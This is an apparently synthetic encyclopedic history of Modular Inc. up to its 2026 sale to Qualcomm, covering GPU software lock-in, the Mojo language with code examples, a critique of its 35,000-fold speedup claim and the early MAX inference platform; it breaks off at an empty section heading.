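# Modular Inc. from its founding in 2022 to its sale to Qualcomm in 2026

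## Software tied to one maker's chips, and Modular's founding in 2022

Chris Lattner and Tim Davis founded Modular Inc., a Silicon Valley software company, in 2022. It remained independent until the chipmaker Qualcomm completed its purchase of the company in July 2026. Modular built software for running artificial intelligence (AI) models on chips from different makers without rewriting the code for each. Many AI developers relied on Nvidia's chips and the programming tools that Nvidia supplies with them, so switching to a rival's chips meant extra work rewriting code.

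### From a line of Python to the chip

An AI model is a large set of numbers plus a recipe for combining them with an input, such as a question or a photograph. Training means setting those numbers by running the model over a great deal of data and correcting them a little each time. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Both consist of arithmetic, much of it a single operation, the multiplication of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). Johnson, Dakkak and Jarvis (2023), in *AI's compute fragmentation*, an article on Modular's blog, wrote that this operation takes up roughly 45 to 60 per cent of the running time of many popular models. Chip designers have focused on it so heavily that Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025), in *All in on MatMul?*, warned of an "innovation monoculture".

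The rule itself fits on one line. To get the number in row i and column k of the result, take row i of the first matrix and column k of the second, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the products:

C[i,k] = A[i,1]·B[1,k] + A[i,2]·B[2,k] + … + A[i,n]·B[n,k]

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the chip designer Reiner Pope described matrix multiplication as three nested loops with one multiplication and one addition at every step. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 69 billion steps. No entry of the result depends on any other, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can work on thousands of entries at once.

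Chips built for this kind of work are called accelerators. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed to draw images. In *Why ML Needs a New Programming Language* (2025), an episode of the podcast Signals and Threads, Lattner and host Ron Minsky explained how the demands of AI changed GPUs. An Nvidia GPU runs its threads (separate streams of instructions) in groups of typically 32 that move in lockstep. Later models add tensor cores, which are circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) has no such threads and consists largely of very big matrix units.

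A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Programmers write it in a language they can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the chip. Pham (2025), in a thesis at the University of Alberta, divides a kernel into an algorithm, which defines the result, and a schedule, which determines how the chip computes it. The algorithm is the same on every chip, but the schedule depends on the hardware, mostly because of memory. Johnson and colleagues note that on a CPU (the general-purpose processor in every computer), reading from the fastest cache takes about a nanosecond and reading from main memory takes about a hundred. Large matrices do not fit in the fast memory, so the programmer cuts them into tiles that do. The best tile size varies with the chip, the shape of the matrices and the number format.

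Suppose a programmer writes `C = A @ B` in Python, using PyTorch, one of the standard frameworks for building AI models. The line specifies a matrix multiplication but not how to carry it out. PyTorch checks where the two matrices are stored. If they are on an Nvidia GPU, it calls cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of ready-made kernels for matrix arithmetic. The library picks a kernel that suits the matrices' shape and number format, and that kernel loads the tiles, feeds them to the tensor cores and writes out the result. The programmer's code would work on any chip, but the calculation becomes specific to Nvidia at the call to cuBLAS, because the library, its kernels and the GPU are all Nvidia's.

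The same Python line works on a GPU from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale*, a 2026 survey of supercomputer design, explains that PyTorch keeps "cuda", the name of Nvidia's software, as its label for the AMD device, while AMD's library rocBLAS replaces cuBLAS underneath. On El Capitan, a supercomputer built with AMD chips, PyTorch's check for whether CUDA is available returns "True".

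### Why a change of chips costs effort and speed

CUDA, which turned 20 in 2026, is Nvidia's proprietary software for programming its GPUs. It consists of a dialect of C++, a compiler and many libraries. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is open source. Its programming interface, HIP, closely copies CUDA's, and a tool called HIPIFY automatically translates CUDA source code into HIP (*HPCTransCompile*, 2025).

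With all this in place, switching can be easy for a model that uses only common operations. But the unchanged Python code now calls different kernels, and it runs only as fast as those kernels allow. Kernels that no library contains are a bigger problem. Researchers invent new operations, and engineers write special kernels to speed up old ones. When they write these in CUDA, somebody has to port them.

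In scientific computing, the effort of moving CUDA code to AMD chips varies widely. *Extending the reach of real-space real-time TDDFT* (2026) reports that the developers of Octopus, a program that simulates electrons in matter, found it straightforward to replace CUDA with HIP because most functions match one to one. They still wrote optimisations for AMD alone. A team porting a data-analysis library for particle physics had a harder time. According to *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (2026), a direct port of a well-tuned CUDA kernel for irregular data can run five to ten times slower on AMD hardware because of the chip's architecture, regardless of how mature AMD's tools are. The team closed the gap by restructuring the kernels, for example by splitting up operations that CUDA programmers would combine, but this took people who understood both chips.

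*Kaizen* (2026) estimates that porting a large scientific program by hand can take months. Automatic translation is also incomplete where a CUDA library has a function that ROCm lacks, and *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability of FFT-Based GPU-Accelerated Algorithms for Block-Triangular Toeplitz Matrices* (2025) uses custom code to fill such gaps. The fastest programs may contain little that can be translated. *HipKittens* (2025) reports that the fastest AI kernels for AMD chips are written in raw assembly, the lowest-level instructions a person can write, with computation and memory access interleaved by hand. Such code is written for one chip and often fails to reach the best speed even on the same maker's next model. Lattner said on Signals and Threads that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs cannot always run kernels written for the preceding Hopper generation.

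Nvidia benefits from a feedback loop. Most developers own its GPUs, so they write and tune new software for those GPUs first, which gives the next developer a reason to buy them too. *Trying to break Nvidia's lock-in* (Heath, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called CUDA the company's "flywheel" at its conference in March 2026.

### Earlier attempts at portable code

Others had tried to make software less dependent on one maker's chips long before Modular. The fullest critical account of their attempts is a series of articles Lattner wrote for Modular's blog in 2025. He had worked on two of the systems, but he was also selling a replacement, and he judged each attempt against his own wish list.

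OpenCL, which Lattner helped implement at Apple in 2008, gave programmers one C-like language for CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. It is still useful on Android phones, but in AI it lost to CUDA. Modular's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 5* attributes this to the way the industry ran OpenCL. Apple gave a written specification to the Khronos Group, a standards body, without a complete working implementation that everyone could share, so each chipmaker built and maintained its own version. The chipmakers on the committee were also competitors, and they kept new features to themselves until their chips had shipped. OpenCL never got standard support for tensor cores, and Lattner says that, as a result, its code takes five to ten times as long to run as CUDA code.

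TVM and XLA are compilers that generate kernels from a description of the whole model, which replaced much of the work of writing them by hand. Their main advantage is fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. For example, a model often multiplies two matrices and then sets every negative number in the result to zero. A fused kernel does both steps before writing to memory, whereas two separate kernels would write the entire product to memory and read it back between steps. Fusion can double the speed, according to Lattner (2025) in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6*, but no team could write fused kernels by hand for every combination of hundreds of operations.

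TVM began at the University of Washington in about 2016 and won contributions from Arm, Qualcomm and others. Lattner complains that these firms split it into incompatible versions and that it was slow to exploit tensor cores. Hundreds of engineers at Google, including Lattner, worked on XLA, which made TPUs the strongest alternative to Nvidia's chips. But Google's own TPU compiler is closed, and Lattner says the public version gets much of its speed on Nvidia GPUs by calling Nvidia's libraries.

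With Triton, programmers write kernels themselves again, in a Python-like language that operates on whole blocks of data instead of single threads. Philippe Tillet created it at Harvard and later took it to OpenAI. OpenAI's introduction shows a kernel for a common operation with almost none of the explicit thread coordination that CUDA requires. Lattner (2025), in *What about Triton and Python eDSLs?*, praised Triton's ease of use but said it usually lost about 20 per cent of speed on Nvidia's H100. He added that code tuned for one GPU runs poorly on the next, that AMD support lagged far behind, and that Triton was "not useful" for inference.

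Outsiders agree with part of this. After a decade of running models on different platforms, Pete Warden observed in *Why are ML Compilers so Hard?* (2021) that such compilers did well in particular areas but had not become the main way most people ran models. *HipKittens* supports Lattner's argument in the case of AMD. Compilers like Triton can produce code for AMD's chips, but by late 2025 their makers had not released a comprehensive set of fast kernels for those chips.

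On inference, though, the verdict looks too harsh. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI hardware, reports that the engines that serve models to users rely on Triton for fused operations and other jobs that no vendor library covers. The firm values Triton because several chipmakers support it. The technology writer maderix notes in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?* that Triton is the default kernel generator in PyTorch's own compiler, and that Google trains its Gemini models with XLA. These systems had found major uses, but none had delivered one body of code that ran at full speed on every maker's chips.

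### LLVM, MLIR and the two founders

Lattner built his reputation by solving a similar problem for CPUs. A conventional compiler has a front end that reads the programming language, an optimiser that improves the program, and a back end that writes instructions for a particular chip. Ten languages and ten chips would need a hundred compilers if each pairing had its own, but only ten front ends and ten back ends if they all shared a common intermediate form.

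LLVM, which Lattner started in 2000 and developed at the University of Illinois, supplies that shared middle and the back ends as a set of open-source libraries. Rust, Julia, Swift and CUDA all build on it. Lattner (2025) wrote in *Why do HW companies struggle to build AI software?* that by writing one LLVM back end, a CPU maker could get Linux, web browsers and other software to run on its chip.

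He joined Apple in 2005 and built Clang, a compiler for C and C++, on top of LLVM. In 2010 he began working nights and weekends on Swift, which Apple released in 2014 and which is now its main language for iPhone apps. By 2016 he was running the company's developer tools. In *Chris Lattner, Modular*, an interview with the venture firm DFJ Growth, he traced his turn to AI to that year, when he noticed that the Photos app could recognise a dog and realised he had no idea how to program that. He briefly led the software team for Tesla's Autopilot driving system, then went to Google in 2017 to work on the software for TPUs.

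There he found that every AI framework had its own compiler machinery, much of it poor. LLVM was little help because it had developed around CPUs, and its single intermediate form is close to the chip's instructions. In 2018 his manager, Jeff Dean, suggested that he build something to unify the frameworks' compiler machinery. The result was MLIR, a framework for building compilers that represents a program at several levels of detail. One level can hold the instruction to multiply two matrices, a lower level can hold the loops over tiles, and a still lower level can hold the operations of a particular chip. Compiler engineers define these levels, called dialects, to suit their own field and reuse the common machinery for everything else. Google released MLIR as open source and gave it to the LLVM Foundation. Triton, the public version of XLA and parts of CUDA now use it.

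Yet MLIR did not give the industry a common AI stack. Lattner (2025) writes in *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* that MLIR's first developers, himself included, left Google, many for chip companies, and built competing products on it. Dialects for AI multiplied before anyone had the authority to reject contributions.

Tim Davis worked on the product side at Google. He had founded TensorFlow Lite, the version of Google's AI framework that runs on phones, according to *Modular* (2022), a note by GV, which led Modular's first funding round. Management assigned him to help Lattner, who by his own account did not welcome it. Davis told him that being right mattered little unless other people understood that he was right, and the two became friends. GV credits them jointly with building MLIR, but Lattner's history of the project starts with himself and four colleagues at a whiteboard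 and does not mention Davis. Lattner next led engineering at SiFive, a chip designer, while Davis stayed at Google.

### The founding and the case for a neutral company

The two began planning late in 2021. On 20 January 2022, the blogger John Gruber (2022) noted that Lattner had left SiFive that month and quoted the new company's home page, where the company promised to bring software and hardware together with a "just works" approach. The company also wrote there that the fundamental research was done and that the systems now had to be rebuilt from first principles.

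On 26 April the founders published their argument that PyTorch, TensorFlow and CUDA had grown into sprawling systems whose parts nobody could take out and reuse (Modular, 2022). They said that chipmakers could not plug their products into these systems and each had to build a whole software stack, which left the industry with dozens of incompatible toolchains. They compared this to the early 1990s, when C and C++ programmers had to cope with dozens of proprietary compilers, each with its own quirks. GCC, a free compiler that ran on many kinds of machine, ended that fragmentation, and LLVM then showed how much more people could do with a compiler made of separable parts. The founders considered AI software to be in its infancy and expected it to develop the same way.

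Others shared Modular's complaint about fragmentation. Seven months earlier, the machine-learning engineer Chip Huyen (2021) had written that new hardware kept leading to new compilers, and that a compiler that simply worked was still many years away. The historical parallel with GCC and LLVM is less convincing, because GCC was free, LLVM came out of a university, and neither had investors to repay. MLIR is also an awkward precedent, since it was highly modular and nearly every chipmaker adopted it, yet their software stacks remained separate. Lattner later explained that engineers build what their employers pay for, which would mean the problem lies in incentives that better software design cannot change.

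The second essay, published on 30 June 2022, was about incentives. In *The Case for a Next-Generation AI Developer Platform*, Lattner, Davis and Johnson (2022) wrote that large technology companies had built AI software to solve their own problems and that everyone else lived on "trickle down infrastructure". None of these companies had a business reason to support all chips, clouds and frameworks equally, because each had its own products to promote, such as Google's TPUs and cloud or Apple's phones. They concluded that the work needed a "neutral company" with no hardware or cloud of its own to favour. Lattner made the same argument about chipmakers on *Signals and Threads*, where he called the problem structural. He said that nearly everyone able to write the lowest layer of software works for a hardware firm, and that AMD is not going to pay its engineers to improve Nvidia's GPUs.

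Lattner told DFJ Growth that the plan required hiring from Apple, Google, Meta and Tesla, and therefore a lot of venture capital. In a November 2022 post, Modular wrote that many of its staff had felt held back by politics or indecision at previous employers.

As an independent company, Modular had to rely on investors' money until customers paid for its software, whereas a chipmaker can fund software from chip sales. It also needed the cooperation of companies whose products it meant to displace. WIRED's report on the eventual sale, *Qualcomm Buys Buzzy Chip Startup Modular for Nearly $4 Billion*, calls this position "tricky". Lattner had also told his team to beat Nvidia's software on Nvidia's own GPUs, despite Nvidia's head start of well over a decade. He later called that goal ridiculous but said somebody had to attempt it.

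With $30 million from GV and other investors, the founders first proposed to build a platform between the frameworks and the chips. Common interfaces would accept developers' existing PyTorch or TensorFlow models with no code changes. Compilers underneath would target many kinds of hardware, from data-centre servers to phones, and makers of custom chips could plug in their own. The essays of 2022 mention no new programming language, and Lattner has said that he started the company determined not to invent one, since languages take years to build and programmers are slow to adopt them. He changed his mind when his team found no existing language that could express fast kernels for several makers' chips, and Modular introduced Mojo in May 2023.

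## The Mojo programming language, introduced in May 2023

### From hand-written MLIR to a language

For most of its first year, Modular had no programming language. Its engineers built the code-generating back end of a compiler but no front end. Modular later explained that they wrote test programs directly in MLIR for some months to find out whether their approach to code generation worked before they designed a syntax. In Latent Space's *The Shape of Compute*, a 2025 podcast interview, Lattner said their goal was to multiply matrices on Intel's CPUs faster than MKL, Intel's own maths library, in several number formats. They succeeded, but he called writing MLIR by hand "really horrible". An AI engine needs many more operations than matrix multiplication, and nobody wanted to write them all by hand.

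Extending an existing language would have given Modular a working compiler and a community from the start. In *Mojo vision*, its account of the language's aims, the company says it rejected this option because C++, Rust, Julia and Swift were developed around CPUs and lack support for features of AI chips such as 6-bit floating-point numbers. Modular could also have embedded a small kernel language in Python, as Triton's developers did. The company grants that this is fairly easy, but objects that Python's grammar limits what such a language can express and that programming tools work badly with embedded languages. Creating a new language removes those limits but takes a great deal of work. Modular notes that CUDA, as an extension of C++, is less ambitious.

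That comparison also weakens Modular's case for a new language. Nvidia became dominant with an extended version of an old language, and Triton became widely used as a language embedded in an existing one, so neither fast kernels nor popularity requires a new language. Modular's case depends on its larger aim of getting full speed from every maker's chips with one codebase.

On 2 May 2023, Lattner, Davis and the product lead Eric Johnson announced two products in *A unified, extensible platform to superpower your AI* (2023). One was the inference engine, which had been the company's first aim. The other was the Mojo language, in which Modular's staff had written all of the engine's kernels. They wrote that Mojo combined the usability of Python with the performance of C. A few partners got early access to the engine. Everyone else could sign up for the Mojo Playground, a website for trying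 the language. Modular planned to release a downloadable version of Mojo in September.

Some well-known programmers were enthusiastic about Mojo. In *Mojo may be the biggest programming language advance in decades*, Jeremy Howard (2023) compared the experience to his first use of Visual Basic, when he drew a button on the screen, typed one line of code and had a working application. Modular also promised in the announcement that Mojo would run on accelerators, but early users could not test that. A programmer whose trial appeared in PyCoder's Weekly found that the language ran only on Intel CPUs under Linux. Lattner told Latent Space that Modular did not start working on GPUs until its third year.

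### How the language works

Mojo code looks like Python, with the same indentation, loops and lists. Modular chose this syntax because most AI researchers already know it. In an early document, *Why Mojo*, the company describes a "two-world problem". Python is too slow for heavy arithmetic, so developers of libraries such as PyTorch write the demanding parts in C++ and need another language, such as CUDA, for GPUs. Researchers who want to change those parts have to learn the other languages, and most debuggers cannot follow a program from Python into C. Modular wanted Mojo to be a single language for all of this work.

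A Mojo program can import existing Python modules because Mojo passes them to CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The imported code runs no faster than it does in Python. By 2025 Modular had also made Mojo callable from Python. Lattner recommended this for large Python programs with one slow part, since developers could move a few loops into a Mojo file and leave the rest unchanged.

Most of Mojo's speed on a single processor core starts with static types. A Python variable can hold a number and later a word, so the interpreter has to check its type before each operation. In Mojo, the programmer declares the types of a function's inputs, so the compiler can choose the right machine instructions in advance. Programmers define new data types with structs, which resemble Python classes except that fields can't be added while the program is running. This lets the compiler give each field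 a fixed place in memory.

Programs also have to release memory they no longer need. Python counts the references to every object while the program runs, and many languages use a garbage collector, a routine that periodically searches memory for discarded objects. Both take time at moments the programmer does not control. Mojo avoids both by giving each value an owner, an idea it takes from Rust. The compiler works out where the program last uses a value and inserts the clean-up code there. To pass a value to a new owner, the programmer marks it with `^`. The tester in PyCoder's Weekly had to use this mark and write a special method just to return an array from a function.

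Ownership also helps the compiler catch mistakes. Suppose a program keeps a reference to one item in a list and then adds more items. The list may outgrow its space and move elsewhere in memory, leaving the reference pointing at the old location. According to Modular (2026), the compiler detects this error as of version 1.0. It can still miss other unsafe code, and Modular does not expect to fix this fully until the next phase of development.

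Mojo's most important feature for portability is its distinction between parameters and arguments, terms that programmers often use interchangeably. Parameters go in square brackets and have fixed values by the time the compiler generates code, while arguments go in round brackets and get their values when the program runs. In the call `enqueue_create_buffer[DType.float32](1000)`, which reserves GPU memory, the number format is a parameter and the length is an argument. A programmer can make a kernel's tile size a parameter, and the compiler will then produce a specialised version for each size requested. The `comptime if` statement includes or drops code during compilation, for example depending on whether the machine has a GPU.

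C++ programmers do similar things with templates, and Modular says it wanted the same power with clearer error messages and faster compilation. On Signals and Threads, Lattner and Minsky discussed how this approach still requires programmers to deal with the details of the hardware, but lets them package their solutions for others to reuse.

Mojo has vector types for the SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") instructions in modern CPUs, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. A 512-bit register, for example, holds eight 64-bit numbers. In Mojo, `SIMD[DType.float64, 8]` is an ordinary type whose parameters are the number format and the width. Adding two values of this type adds eight pairs of numbers. On a chip with narrower registers, the programmer can change the width and keep the rest of the code.

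To compile Mojo, Modular built a system on MLIR code-named KGEN, for "kernel generator". It represents a function with its parameters still open and fills them in later, so it can compile the same source for several kinds of chip. Because Mojo kernels exist as MLIR before the compiler fills in their parameters, Modular's MAX platform can also inspect a customer's own kernel and combine it with its neighbours in the model, a step called fusion. Compilers usually cannot do this with the finished kernels in a chipmaker's library.

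### A vector addition on two chips

GPU kernels are ordinary Mojo functions. The example below adds two lists of 1,000 numbers. It follows Modular's tutorial *Get started with GPU programming*, which uses version 1.0 syntax, but omits the import lines and the code that copies the lists to the GPU.

```mojo
comptime dtype = DType.float32
comptime n = 1000
comptime shape = row_major[n]()

def add(
    a: TileTensor[dtype, type_of(shape), MutAnyOrigin],
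    b: TileTensor[dtype, type_of(shape), MutAnyOrigin],
    c: TileTensor[dtype, type_of(shape), MutAnyOrigin],
):
    var i = block_idx.x * block_dim.x + thread_idx.x
    if i < n:
        c[i] = a[i] + b[i]
```

The three `comptime` lines set values for the compiler: 32-bit numbers, a length of 1,000, and a layout in which the numbers lie one after another in memory. A `TileTensor` is a view of a stretch of memory that carries this information in its type. The function has no loop, because the GPU runs it once for every element, each time in a separate thread. The main program starts it with one line:

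```mojo
ctx.enqueue_function[add](a, b, c, grid_dim=4, block_dim=256)
```

`ctx` represents the GPU. The kernel's name is in square brackets because the compiler has to translate it for that GPU. The line launches four blocks of 256 threads, 1,024 in all. Each thread calculates its position from its block number and its own number within the block. Thread 5 of block 2, counting from zero, adds the two entries at position 2 × 256 + 5 = 517. In the tutorial, the first list holds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the second holds half of each number, so this thread writes 517 + 258.5 = 775.5. The last 24 threads have positions beyond the end of the list, and the `if` stops them from writing there.

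The compiler sets the number format, length and layout of the lists before the kernel starts, so the compiled code doesn't have to look them up. The contents of the lists can change from run to run.

If a programmer moves this program from an Nvidia GPU to an AMD one, the Mojo code stays the same, but the compiler produces different instructions. For Nvidia's chips it produces PTX, a low-level code similar to assembly, without using Nvidia's CUDA toolkit, as fnands observed in *A quick first look at GPU programming in Mojo*. The hardware also splits a block of 256 threads differently, into eight lockstep groups of 32 on an Nvidia GPU and four groups of 64 on AMD's data-centre chips.

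Vector addition is an easy case because each thread only reads two numbers and adds them. A fast matrix multiplication needs tiles and matrix instructions that suit the chip, and programmers have to write those parts for each family of chips, in Mojo as in any other language. Modular is betting that chips have enough in common to keep these parts small. It cites Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which extend the earlier Ampere design, and AMD's MI300, which it says overlaps with both. The work of supporting a new chip should then be proportional to how much that chip differs from earlier ones. Lattner conceded to Latent Space that Nvidia's H100 and AMD's chips are "actually quite different", but said that programmers could still share a lot of code between them. The vector addition example shows that one Mojo program can run on both companies' chips, but not how fast a demanding kernel runs on each.

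### The claim of a 35,000-fold speedup

At the launch, Modular advertised Mojo as 35,000 times faster than Python. The figure came from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. For each pixel, the program takes a complex number c, starts with z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. If z gets more than 2 away from zero, the pixel lies outside the set. If this hasn't happened after 1,000 rounds, the program counts the pixel as inside.

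Modular explained the figure in a series of blog posts that summer. In *How Mojo gets a 35,000x speedup over Python* (2023), Abdul Dakkak, one of its compiler engineers, wrote that the number had drawn scrutiny, "as it should". He improved the program step by step, using an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels and a server with 88 processor cores. By the end of the second post, it ran about 26,000 times faster than the Python version. A copy of the third post, which Homer (2024) posted as *Mojo Part 3*, describes the last step.

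| Change to the program | Gain from this step | Total speedup over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the code with declared types | 46× | 46× |
| Simplify the arithmetic | 1.9× | 89× |
| Process eight pixels at once with vector instructions | 5.9× | 527× |
| Use vectors wider than the hardware's registers | 1.7× | 875× |
| Spread the rows of the image over 88 cores | 30× | 26,194× |
| Share out the rows more evenly | 2.6× | 68,000× |

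The first step involved little more than declaring a type for the function's input. Dakkak then avoided computing a square root in each iteration by comparing the squared distance with 4 instead of the distance with 2. Vector instructions could in theory have made the program eight times faster by processing eight pixels at once, but each group takes as long as its slowest pixel. Using vectors four times as wide as a register kept more of the processor's arithmetic units busy.

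Spreading the work over 88 cores made the program only 30 times faster because some rows of the image need fewer than 1,000 iterations in total and others more than 800,000. Most cores finished their share and sat idle while a few worked through the middle of the image. Dakkak made each row a separate job and let the cores take new rows as they became free, which raised the total speedup well above the advertised figure.

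Modular reached the speedup it claimed, but the two largest gains came from replacing interpreted Python with compiled code and from using 88 cores instead of one, both of which are possible in other languages. Modular's product page *The expressiveness of Python, with the performance of C* lists 1,027 seconds for Python, 46.1 for PyPy (a faster Python implementation), 0.20 for C++ without vector instructions and 0.03 for Mojo. C++ is therefore about 5,000 times faster than Python, and Mojo is about seven times faster than C++, roughly what Dakkak gained from vector instructions. The page also labels Mojo's result 68,000 times faster, although 1,027 divided by 0.03 is about 34,000. Modular may have updated the label without updating the time.

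For AI the baseline is a bigger problem, because hardly anyone does heavy arithmetic in plain Python. In the month of the launch, jmkopper (2023) objected in *Benchmarking Mojo, Julia, and Python + NumPy* that Modular had compared fully optimised Mojo with plain Python, whereas most Python users rely on packages written in C or C++ for their calculations. PyTorch runs matrix multiplications in compiled kernels on many cores or a GPU, so its users already have most of the speedup shown in the table.

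In its posts, Modular also compared Mojo with one of those packages, NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays of numbers. Single-core Mojo code without vector instructions was about 15 times faster than NumPy, which was only five times faster than plain Python. But the Mandelbrot set suits NumPy poorly, because the library works on whole arrays and so keeps processing pixels whose calculations have finished. Dakkak chose the problem partly because it is irregular in this way and needs almost no access to memory. AI models are closer to the opposite, since their matrix arithmetic is regular enough to suit array libraries and its speed often depends on memory. A better test would compare a Mojo kernel with the chipmaker's own library on the same chip.

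The posts show that a programmer can write all of these optimisations in a language that resembles Python. Dakkak said that Modular's engineers used the same methods for the kernels in its AI engine. In 2025 Lattner was still telling Latent Space that Mojo was "tens of thousands of times faster than Python", while the show's summary put the usual gain at 10 to 100 times.

### The promise of a superset of Python

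In *Why Mojo*, Modular said its long-term goal was to make Mojo a superset of Python, meaning that every Python program would also be a valid Mojo program. It said that users should not have to go through anything like the move from Python 2 to Python 3, which had been painful because old programs stopped working. The company admitted that Mojo did not yet have classes, which most larger Python programs use, but was confident of reaching its goal. It considered Lattner's earlier work on Clang about ten times as complex as building a compatible replacement for Python. Modular also promised a tool that would convert Python code to Mojo automatically.

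Many people took the goal of making Mojo a superset of Python as a description of the existing product. In *Mojo may be the biggest programming advance in decades*, a blog entry about Howard's article, Simon Willison (2023) called Mojo a superset of Python and wrote that existing Python code "should work unmodified". People who tried running Python code in Mojo soon found that it often did not work unmodified.

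Modular changed course in 2025 and announced a new statement of aims and a roadmap in a post on its forum, *Mojo Vision Document and Roadmap*. By September it was describing its main focus as fast, portable code rather than "quickly achieving surface-level Python compatibility". The *Mojo roadmap* left classes, inheritance and untyped variables to a distant third phase and said that Mojo "may or may not evolve into a full superset of Python". A forum member asked whether this meant that Modular would no longer supply the conversion tool. Someone replied that people shouldn't read too much into the sentence and that such a tool was too far off to discuss.

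The fullest debate took place in another forum thread, *Mojo as a Python superset*, where Joey argued that Modular should keep working towards the goal alongside its other plans. He wrote that people could adopt Mojo one piece at a time if it ran existing Python code. He added that developers could run Python's own tests against Mojo, and that beginners would not have to think about memory right away.

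Another member, owenhilyard, replied that Modular had tried to do both at once and kept running into conflicts between the two kinds of language. The Mojo compiler must determine before the program runs whether a value's type allows it to be copied or moved, which it often cannot do for an untyped Python object. Most versions of Python also have a lock that lets only one thread run at a time. If any function could receive a Python object, every function might have to wait for the lock, which would ruin the speed of parallel code. Some Mojo values are also unsafe to pass to Python. For example, a reference to part of a string must disappear before the string does, and Python's reference counting cannot guarantee that. Joey accepted that developing Mojo independently was the better path.

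Chris Lattner wrote in the same thread that making Mojo a superset of Python was still a goal but not a priority. An early attempt to support untyped values, made before the type system was ready, had led to constant bug reports. He argued that continuing with it would have made "a false promise of compatibility". He also thought that people read too much into the word "superset". C++ is considered a superset of C even though some C programs do not compile as C++, and he expected Mojo to eventually have the same relationship to Python.

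The technical reasons for the change are convincing, but the comparison with C++ holds only in part. Programmers could compile much of their existing C code as C++ from early on, whereas Mojo still has no classes more than three years after its launch. Modular's own needs also led to the change. The company describes itself as Mojo's largest user, and it needed fast kernels for its platform far more than it needed Python's dynamic features.

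People drawn by Mojo's original promise felt let down. In a thread titled *Is Mojo an application programming language or a systems programming language?*, one user accepted that a company may change its goals but wanted a clear answer. He wrote that if Mojo was meant for Python programmers, they had a vast amount of code they did not want to rewrite, and that he would leave if it was a systems language. The person who replied pointed him to the roadmap, whose first phase was about fast kernels.

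### Breaking changes, a closed compiler and the roadmap

The same user had complained about renamed features, and Modular's own examples show how much the language changed. In the Mandelbrot posts of 2023, Dakkak declared functions with `fn`, constants with `alias` and many variables with `let`. The GPU tutorial for version 1.0 uses `def`, `comptime` and `var`. Modular was still merging several pointer types into one and renaming other features in its last round of changes before that version. Library maintainers had to keep revising code that had worked a few months earlier. Modular conceded in *The path to Mojo 1.0* (2025) that the pace of change had been a challenge, and when it released 1.0 it acknowledged that frequent changes had made long-term projects difficult for the community.

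Critics also objected to the closed compiler. Modular had opened Mojo's standard library, to which nearly 200 people have contributed, but it kept the compiler, the program that turned Mojo into machine code, proprietary. Users could not fix the compiler themselves and had no assurance that anyone would maintain it if the start-up failed or changed hands. Keeping it closed was awkward for a company that promised to free developers from dependence on Nvidia's proprietary software.

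Lattner defended the slow opening in his interview with Latent Space. He described Modular's first three years as research, during which he had not wanted people to rely on the software. He said that inviting outsiders in six or twelve months earlier would have been "a huge mess", because so much would have broken. This is a fair reason for delaying wide use but a weaker one for withholding the source code, since a company can publish experimental code with a warning. His explanation also fits poorly with the 2023 launch, when Modular advertised Mojo to all AI developers.

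The roadmap was Modular's main answer to the complaints about direction and stability. It divides the language's development into phases:

- Phase 0 built the basics, such as functions, structs and the rules for handling memory.
- Phase 1 aimed at fast kernels for CPUs and accelerators and at easy calls from Python. Modular explicitly left out untyped code and any attempt to match Python's library.
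- Phase 2 extends Mojo to the kinds of programs that people now write in Rust or C++, such as servers. It includes stronger memory safety and better support for tasks that wait on one another.
- Phase 3 would add Python's dynamic features, including classes.

An earlier plan, *What's next for Mojo*, had already prioritised Nvidia's new Blackwell GPUs and calling Mojo from Python. The new roadmap also described what Modular would not do soon.

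In December 2025 Modular said Mojo 1.0 would come at the end of phase 1, and promised to release it in 2026 along with the compiler's source code. Packages that used only the parts of the standard library marked as stable were meant to keep working through every 1.x release. Modular expected to mark relatively few parts as stable at first and add more over time.

The company also announced that this stability would end with version 2.0, which will break existing source code to support some phase 2 features, such as private fields that code outside a struct cannot access. To avoid repeating Python's experience, Modular plans a compiler that accepts both versions and lets old and new packages work together in one program, so that developers can convert their code one package at a time.

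Modular released a beta in May 2026 and described the language as feature-complete for version 1.0. The final version came out in August, two weeks after Qualcomm completed its purchase of the company, and the compiler's source code followed later in the year.

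## The MAX platform, from CPU engine to GPU serving, 2023 to early 2026

### An engine for existing models on CPUs

MAX began as the inference engine that Modular announced alongside Mojo on 2 May 2023. Developers often trained a model in PyTorch or TensorFlow, then converted it with separate tools for each kind of chip before deploying it. The engine loaded the trained model directly and ran it from a few lines of Python or C++. It accepted inputs of varying length, such as sentences, and developers could add their own operations in Mojo. Companies could keep the software that received their users' requests, such as TensorFlow Serving or Nvidia's Triton Inference Server (unrelated to the Triton language).

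Modular wrote that the same package would work on CPUs, GPUs and other chips, but gave speed figures only for CPUs from Intel, AMD and Amazon. A month later, *Accelerating AI model serving with the Modular AI Engine* (Nikitin and Johnson, 2023) still promoted the package's speed on the CPUs that cloud companies rent out.

Modular introduced the name MAX, short for Modular Accelerated Xecution, at its first conference, on 4 December 2023. The name covered the engine, a serving layer and Mojo, according to Modular's *Key announcements from ModCon 2023* (2023). Modular also announced a preview of GPU support, in partnership with Nvidia. Johnson and Prasanna wrote in *Modular to bring NVIDIA Accelerated Computing to the MAX Platform* (2023) that Modular used CUDA to program Nvidia's chips, so at this stage the company planned to build on Nvidia's software rather than replace it.

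The first public release, a preview for Linux, came on 29 February 2024. It ran models from PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX (a file format that many AI tools can read) on Intel, AMD and Arm CPUs. Modular's *Announcing MAX Developer Edition Preview* (2024), published almost three months after the conference, listed GPU support as "coming soon". GPU support became publicly available that December.

### Why language models pushed Modular to GPUs

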